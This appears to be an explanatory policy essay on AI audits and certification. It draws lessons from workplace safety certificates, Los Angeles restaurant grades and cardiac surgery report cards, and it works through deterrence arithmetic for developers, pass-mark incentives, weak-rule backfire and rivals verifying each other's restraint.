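Certification is harder to study, because companies volunteer for it. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) examines OHSAS 18001, an international standard for managing workplace safety. To get a certificate, a company must show an outside certifier that it has procedures for finding and reducing hazards, but the standard doesn't set a maximum number of injuries.

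American workplaces that sought certificates already had fewer injuries than others, so researchers compared them with similar workplaces that had no certificate. The certified workplaces went on to have about 20% fewer cases of injury and illness. This suggests that certification can both identify safer companies and make them safer.

However, matching can't account for everything. A new manager who cares about safety might apply for a certificate and also repair the machines, but would have repaired them without the certificate. Employers also keep the injury records themselves. The 20% figure is less reliable than the 9.4% from random inspections, but it still makes management standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, harder to dismiss as paperwork.

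### Restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began to give restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. Inspectors scored each restaurant out of 100, and 90 points earned an A. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that scores rose and customers paid more attention to hygiene. Hospitalizations for food-related illnesses fell by about 20% relative to the rest of California.

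The hospital figures mattered because the scores alone could not show whether kitchens had become cleaner. After the county introduced the grades, many restaurants scored 90 or just above. Some had probably cleaned their kitchens a little better to reach an A, but some inspectors may have rounded up an 88 to avoid an argument. Lenient scoring could not reduce hospital admissions, so the fall in illness seemed to show that the kitchens really were cleaner. For years, economists cited the study as a leading example of how disclosure can improve safety.

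In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined whether the grades reduced illness, using more hospital records and separate reports of infectious disease. They found that Southern California had a salmonella outbreak before grading began. When the outbreak ended, illness fell faster there than in the rest of the state, which made the grades appear to be the cause. With better methods, they found no evidence that grading had reduced illness.

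The original study had all four numbers in the formula, but the two groups would not have changed by the same amount without the grades. A similar mistake is easy to make with AI. If a developer hires an auditor after an unusually high number of incidents and then has fewer, the auditor may get credit for a decline that might have happened anyway.

Grades can also stop being useful when nearly everyone gets the top one. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, reports that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. The restaurants may all have been clean, but customers could no longer use the grade to choose between them, and the grade gave a restaurant with an A no reason to improve.

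### Surgeons who avoided sicker patients

In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania published "report cards" on heart bypass surgery, which showed patient death rates for hospitals and individual surgeons. Officials adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons who took difficult cases would not look worse than they were.

*Improving the Outcomes of Coronary Artery Bypass Surgery in New York State* (Hannan et al., 1994) reported that the state's adjusted death rate for bypass surgery fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. But surgeons often know about risks that the official adjustment leaves out, so they can improve their rates by declining patients with those risks. When Schneider and Epstein (1996) surveyed surgeons in Pennsylvania, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients.

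Suppose a surgeon sees 100 patients. Eighty have a 1% chance of dying after the operation, and 20 are very ill and have a 10% chance. If she operates on everyone, she can expect 2.8 deaths, a rate of 2.8%. If she turns away the very ill patients, her published rate drops to 1%. But if 20% of those patients die without surgery, the expected number of deaths among all 100 rises to 4.8.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states, before and after the report cards. They included patients who did not have surgery, so that surgeons' choice of patients would not skew the results. Surgeons in the two states shifted towards healthier patients. Sicker patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to them, but overall the report cards raised costs and worsened health,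 especially for the sickest.

Dranove and colleagues studied only the first few years and limit their conclusion to the short run. Other researchers have disputed how much harm the report cards did. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among elderly patients in New York, compared with 19% nationally, and saw no sign that New Yorkers had lost access to the operation. But their death rates covered only people who had surgery, so a surgeon who avoided risky patients would have helped to lower them.

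Report cards also had a good effect that didn't depend on customers. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, estimated how Pennsylvania's surgeons responded to learning how they compared with their colleagues. Their wish to do well produced a response four times as large as profit did. Engineers at an AI company may feel something similar when an outsider shows them that a rival's safeguards work better, but they would still need managers to give them the time and money to catch up.

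### Telling improvement from gaming

A developer games an audit when it improves the result without reducing the danger. It can do this without lying, as the surgeons did. Whether a change made to pass an audit counts as gaming also depends on what the audit measures. If an inspector checks that saws have guards, an employer who fits one only to please the inspector still protects the person who uses the saw.

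An auditor needs a complete list of a developer's models, because a developer can improve its average by showing only the safer ones, much as a surgeon can by turning away high-risk patients. A developer could also make its chatbot refuse every question about biology. This would nearly eliminate dangerous answers, but students and doctors would lose a useful tool. An auditor would notice that loss only if she also counted refusals of harmless questions.

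Fresh tests also help, as the age gap at Microsoft and Amazon shows. Suppose dangerous answers fall from 10% to 2% on questions an auditor has published, but only from 10% to 8% on similar questions the developer has never seen. Then only a quarter of the apparent improvement carried over to the unseen questions. To make this comparison, the auditor has to write the new questions before the developer makes its changes, and run both sets on the old and the new model.

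The most convincing evidence is a fall in harm, measured by someone who had no part in the grading. In California, injury claims provided that measure. AI catastrophes are too rare to count, so researchers would have to use near misses, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission. Developers hold most of the records of near misses. If publishing them brings a company more trouble than hiding them, it may report fewer even when the number hasn't fallen, much as New York employers withheld unfavourable audits. An auditor who can search the developer's logs could check whether near misses had become less frequent.

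## Whether the consequences outweigh the gain from neglecting safety

A frontier developer deciding whether to neglect safety faces a calculation like that of the New York employers who could withhold a bad audit. Write *G* for what it gains by neglect, *d* for the chance that someone detects the neglect and acts on it, and *L* for what the developer then loses. Scrutiny deters neglect when

*d* × *L* > *G*.

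In the running example, the safety measure costs $10 million and saves the developer $4 million, so *G* is $6 million. Suppose *d* is 40%:

| What the developer loses if caught | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine | $0.4 million | Skips the measure |
| $3 million fine | $1.2 million | Skips the measure |
| $15 million penalty | $6 million | Breaks even |
| Contract worth $50 million in profit | $20 million | Buys the measure |

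The $3 million fine would not deter the developer even if detection were certain, because the developer could pay it and still be $3 million ahead. Losing the contract would deprive the developer only of the profit, not the full contract value. If a $50 million contract left $10 million after costs, the threat of losing it would add only $4 million to the expected penalty.

The penalty also has to fall mainly on developers that deserve it. If a careful developer has a chance *e* of suffering the same loss by mistake, the condition becomes

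(*d* − *e*) × *L* > *G*.

With *e* at 10%, the penalty in the example would have to exceed $20 million instead of $15 million.

The gain from neglecting safety can be much larger than $6 million. If skipping a month of tests brought in an extra $60 million, a 40% chance of detection would deter the developer only if the penalty exceeded $150 million.

### What a developer can lose

The consequences open to regulators, customers and investors vary greatly in size, and several are not yet in force:

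| Consequence | Largest loss | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California fines | $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York fines | $1 million, then $3 million | Start in January 2027 |
| Illinois fines | $1 million, then $3 million | Start in January 2027, or 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |
| EU fines | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force since August 2026 |
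| EU restriction or withdrawal of a model | Profit from the European market | In force since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act fines | $1 million per violation per day | Bill in Congress |
| Lost government contracts | Profit on the contracts | Possible now, but general audit requirements are only a proposal |
| Lost insurance | Higher costs, and customers who insist on cover | Possible now, but compulsory cover is only a proposal |
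| Fall in share price | Up to the company's whole value | Possible now |

The state fines are small relative to the revenue of the companies the laws cover. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three state laws apply their main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. Because the laws are similar, one failure could in principle violate all three, but three first fines would total $3 million, half of what the developer in the example gains. A state might count one failure as several violations, which would raise the total.

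In Illinois, the maximum first fine for failing to get an audit is about the price of a moderately thorough one. A developer that cared only about money might therefore risk the fine. The law has a separate fine of $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement, according to Wilson Sonsini, an American law firm.

The maximum EU fine rises with a developer's revenue. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 3% is $15 million, exactly the penalty needed to close the gap if the chance of detection is 40%. For a developer with ten times the revenue, a 4% chance of paying the maximum would be enough. But the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page requires the Commission to keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. The same maximum applies to a developer that refuses access to a model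 or gives the Commission misleading information. If the fine for obstruction were small, a developer would pay it to avoid a large one for what inspectors would find.

According to its *Article 93* page, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that doesn't comply. If a model earned $2 million a day in profit, a 30-day halt would cost $60 million, and a greater than 10% chance of a halt would deter the developer in the example. However, officials may hesitate to withdraw a product that millions of people and businesses use. Developers know this, so a smaller penalty that officials would readily impose could deter them more.

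Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes Brussels as the world's top AI regulator. But the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), which limits its chance of detecting violations. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how they had changed their practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to follow up such requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The signatories object that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves.

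Customers and insurers could impose larger losses than the American states can. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of the AI they buy and to require frontier suppliers to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. Under that rule, a developer that lost its insurance would also lose its government contracts. The threat is weaker if the government has no good alternative to that developer.

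Even a slight reaction from investors would be enough. For a company worth $500 billion, a 0.003% fall in the share price erases $15 million of market value. Investors do seem to respond to the prospect of regulation. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, links a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares to the Democrats' victory in the November 2026 congressional elections. But the sell-off followed an election rather than an auditor's report. It also hit the big technology companies together, so *d* and *e* in the formula were nearly equal, and no company had a reason to be more careful than its rivals as a result.

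A government could also reduce *G* by paying for safety. A subsidy of slightly more than $6 million would persuade the developer in the example to buy the measure, which would prevent $40 million of expected harm. Tsoy finds that subsidies can raise both safety spending and profits, but they cost public money. Someone would still have to check that the developer had spent the money as promised.

### Why a pass mark rewards safety only up to the mark

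Many audits and certifications are pass or fail. Suppose a customer offers a contract worth $20 million in profit to any developer that scores at least 70 out of 100 for safety, and each extra point costs $1 million. A developer at 55 spends $15 million to pass and still gains $5 million. A developer at 45 would have to spend $25 million, so it doesn't try. A developer at 80 gains nothing from another point, and it could save $10 million on its next model by aiming for 70.

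Certifiers may prefer to report only whether a system passes because doing so is profitable. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that, under certain conditions, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum.

In the earlier example, five companies have systems worth $100, $80, $60, $40 and $20 a month. Suppose one certifier gives all five the same certificate, and buyers assume that any company without it has the $20 system. Buyers then value a certified system at the average, $60, so each company will pay up to $40 a month for the certificate, and the certifier earns $200 a month. If the certifier instead revealed each system's exact value, companies with poor systems would gain little from a certificate, and the certifier could earn at most $90 a month from a single fee. But when all five companies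 have the same certificate, the best system sells for the same price as the worst, so no company has a reason to improve.

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. A rival could offer the company with the $100 system an exact report, and once that company switched, the old certificate would be worth less to the other companies. This is an argument for licensing several verifiers, provided they compete by revealing more and not by being more lenient.

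Sellers may prefer pass marks too. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner acting for society could do better by raising the standard. American energy labels fit this pattern. *Coarse Grades* contrasts the voluntary Energy Star label, which shows only that a product met a standard, with the compulsory EnergyGuide label, which gives the product's energy use and expected cost.

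*Provision of Quality and Certification Intermediaries* models producers that choose the quality of their products, and finds that the amount of information a certifier discloses strongly influences the quality they supply.

An exact safety score would reward every improvement, but only if auditors could measure safety that precisely. METR's estimates for a single model ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, so a two-digit score could mislead buyers more than a pass mark. Broad grades would be a compromise, although companies would still tend to stop at the bottom of each grade, as Los Angeles restaurants did at 90 points. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose don't solve this problem, because they grade the strength of the evidence, not the system's safety.

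### When a weak safety rule lowers safety

Besides rewarding safety too little, a low standard can sometimes reduce it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that work on a product in turn. A developer trains a general model and makes it somewhat safe. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals, and can make it safer. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share.

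In their simplest case, each unit of safety earns 1 unit of revenue, and a company that raises safety by *x* pays *x*². The table assumes that the two split the revenue equally:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist's product must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
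| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to the product's safety whatever the developer does. If the developer added nothing, safety would reach only 0.25 and the developer would lose revenue. Once the law requires the finished product to reach 0.49, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to make up the difference. The developer's profit rises, the specialist's almost disappears, and the product is slightly less safe than before.

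If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum safety level between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and the lowest reduces it by a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, some weak rule will backfire whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. To backfire, the rule must bind only the specialist and set a minimum below the safety level the companies would have reached without it.

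Tsoy's model doesn't reproduce the result, which he attributes to his more realistic treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. The assumption about costs seems especially important. In his model, each extra unit of safety work costs the same, so the businesses that use the AI model add enough to reach the same total however little the provider does. A required minimum below that total therefore doesn't change it or give the provider a new opportunity to save money.

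Which theoretical model is more realistic probably depends on the kind of safety work. A hospital software company might test a less safe AI model more, as Tsoy assumes, or it might add the same filter to any AI model it buys. Both theoretical models also assume that companies obey the rules, so neither predicts what happens when the penalty is too small to make them comply.

The backfire result is more relevant to laws that regulate only the businesses that adapt AI models for particular uses. It is not a direct objection to the Illinois act or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because these bind the developer.

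### Delay, smaller companies and foreign rivals

Audits can delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. If a developer had to wait 30 days for an auditor before releasing the model that earns $2 million a day, it would lose $60 million, six times the cost of the safety measure, and its customers would have to wait too. The Illinois act avoids most of this delay because it requires an audit each year rather than before each release. But an annual audit may find a fault only after the public has been exposed to it for months.

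Compliance also costs a small company proportionally more. A $1 million audit would use up a fifth of the revenue of a company that takes in $5 million. This is the main reason for revenue thresholds. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for compulsory verification is much higher than the states' thresholds. Rep. Obernolte's office published a supporter's argument that tying the bill's coverage to large spending on AI research lets smaller companies focus on building technology.

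A company could train a dangerous model before it earned $500 million, which would leave it below the threshold. Illinois partly closes this gap by requiring smaller companies that train frontier models to publish basic information about those models and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't require them to be audited.

Established companies could still gain an advantage over newcomers if they help to write standards that suit their own methods. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed turning the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal rules that would override state rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). This would replace several sets of rules with one, extend audits to the whole country, and stop states from later demanding more of OpenAI. OpenAI may therefore want safety, predictable and manageable rules, or both.

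Laws are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The Illinois act covers companies that develop, deploy or operate a frontier model at least partly in the state. A foreign company that wants American or European customers has a reason to comply, but one with no sales or property there can ignore a fine. If it publishes its model's weights, people in Illinois can still download the model. Strict rules could also encourage companies to move risky training abroad, although moving staff and data centres would cost far more than an audit.

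Mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's audit, would reduce the burden on companies that operate in many places, though the money saved would be small for a frontier developer. The larger benefit would be to auditors, who are too scarce to repeat the same work for several governments. Illinois offers a limited version by letting developers follow an equivalent federal standard. Wilson Sonsini notes that developers who choose this option and fail to meet the standard would violate the state law. Without a test of equivalence, mutual recognition could let developers choose the most lenient government. The existing state laws already overlap, and Latham & Watkins expect companies that comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for Illinois until its audits begin.

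### Whether rivals can verify each other's restraint

Audits might reduce the pressure to race if companies could use them to check on each other. Suppose two developers can each spend time on testing or rush. The table gives one developer's monthly profit, and its rival faces the same choice:

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | $100 million | $60 million |
| Developer rushes | $120 million | $80 million |

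Each developer earns $20 million more by rushing, whatever the other does, but both would earn more if both tested than if both rushed. They could agree to test, but neither would have a reason to keep the agreement if cheating went unnoticed.

Laufer and colleagues find a similar problem between the developer and the specialist in their model. Both do better under the rule in the last row of their table, but they couldn't achieve this with a promise alone. Once the developer had raised safety to 0.5, the specialist would profit most by stopping at 0.75 instead of 1. An enforced rule makes the promise believable, and both companies would pay something for it. This may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

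A shared auditor could make rival developers' promises not to rush believable even without a fine. If the auditor caught one developer rushing, the other could start rushing too, and each would earn $80 million a month instead of $100 million. With a 40% chance of detection, cheating once brings in an extra $20 million but costs an average of $8 million for each month that remains. Keeping the agreement is therefore more profitable if the race has at least three months left.

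The threat of losing $8 million a month is a weaker deterrent if one breach could decide the race. If rushing once could win a lead worth $1 billion, the losses would take more than ten years to outweigh the gain. Developers that expect AI to speed up its own development may think such a lead is possible, so an agreement between them would need a much larger penalty or nearly certain detection.

A pass mark works well here because rivals need to know only whether each company kept to the agreed limit, and an auditor can tell them that without revealing how the company's models work. Auditors can probably already check whether a company ran the tests it promised before a release. Ruling out a secret training run is much harder and would require one of the two highest levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose.

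The audits under the White House accord don't yet let the six companies check on one another, because each auditor reports to a committee of the audited company's own board. To change that, the companies would have to agree on a common limit and let the auditors tell the other signatories who had broken it. Competition authorities might object to rivals jointly slowing their work, so the companies would probably want the government's approval.

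The accord also leaves out foreign developers, and a company is less likely to hold back if a strong competitor hasn't agreed to do the same. According to Uuk, the EU is seeking a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The signatories of the open letter want the EU to develop its own ways to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results, and to support an international Technology Stability Board proposed by Canada. Governments would need similar ways to verify claims before they could trust each other, since each would have a reason to protect its own companies.
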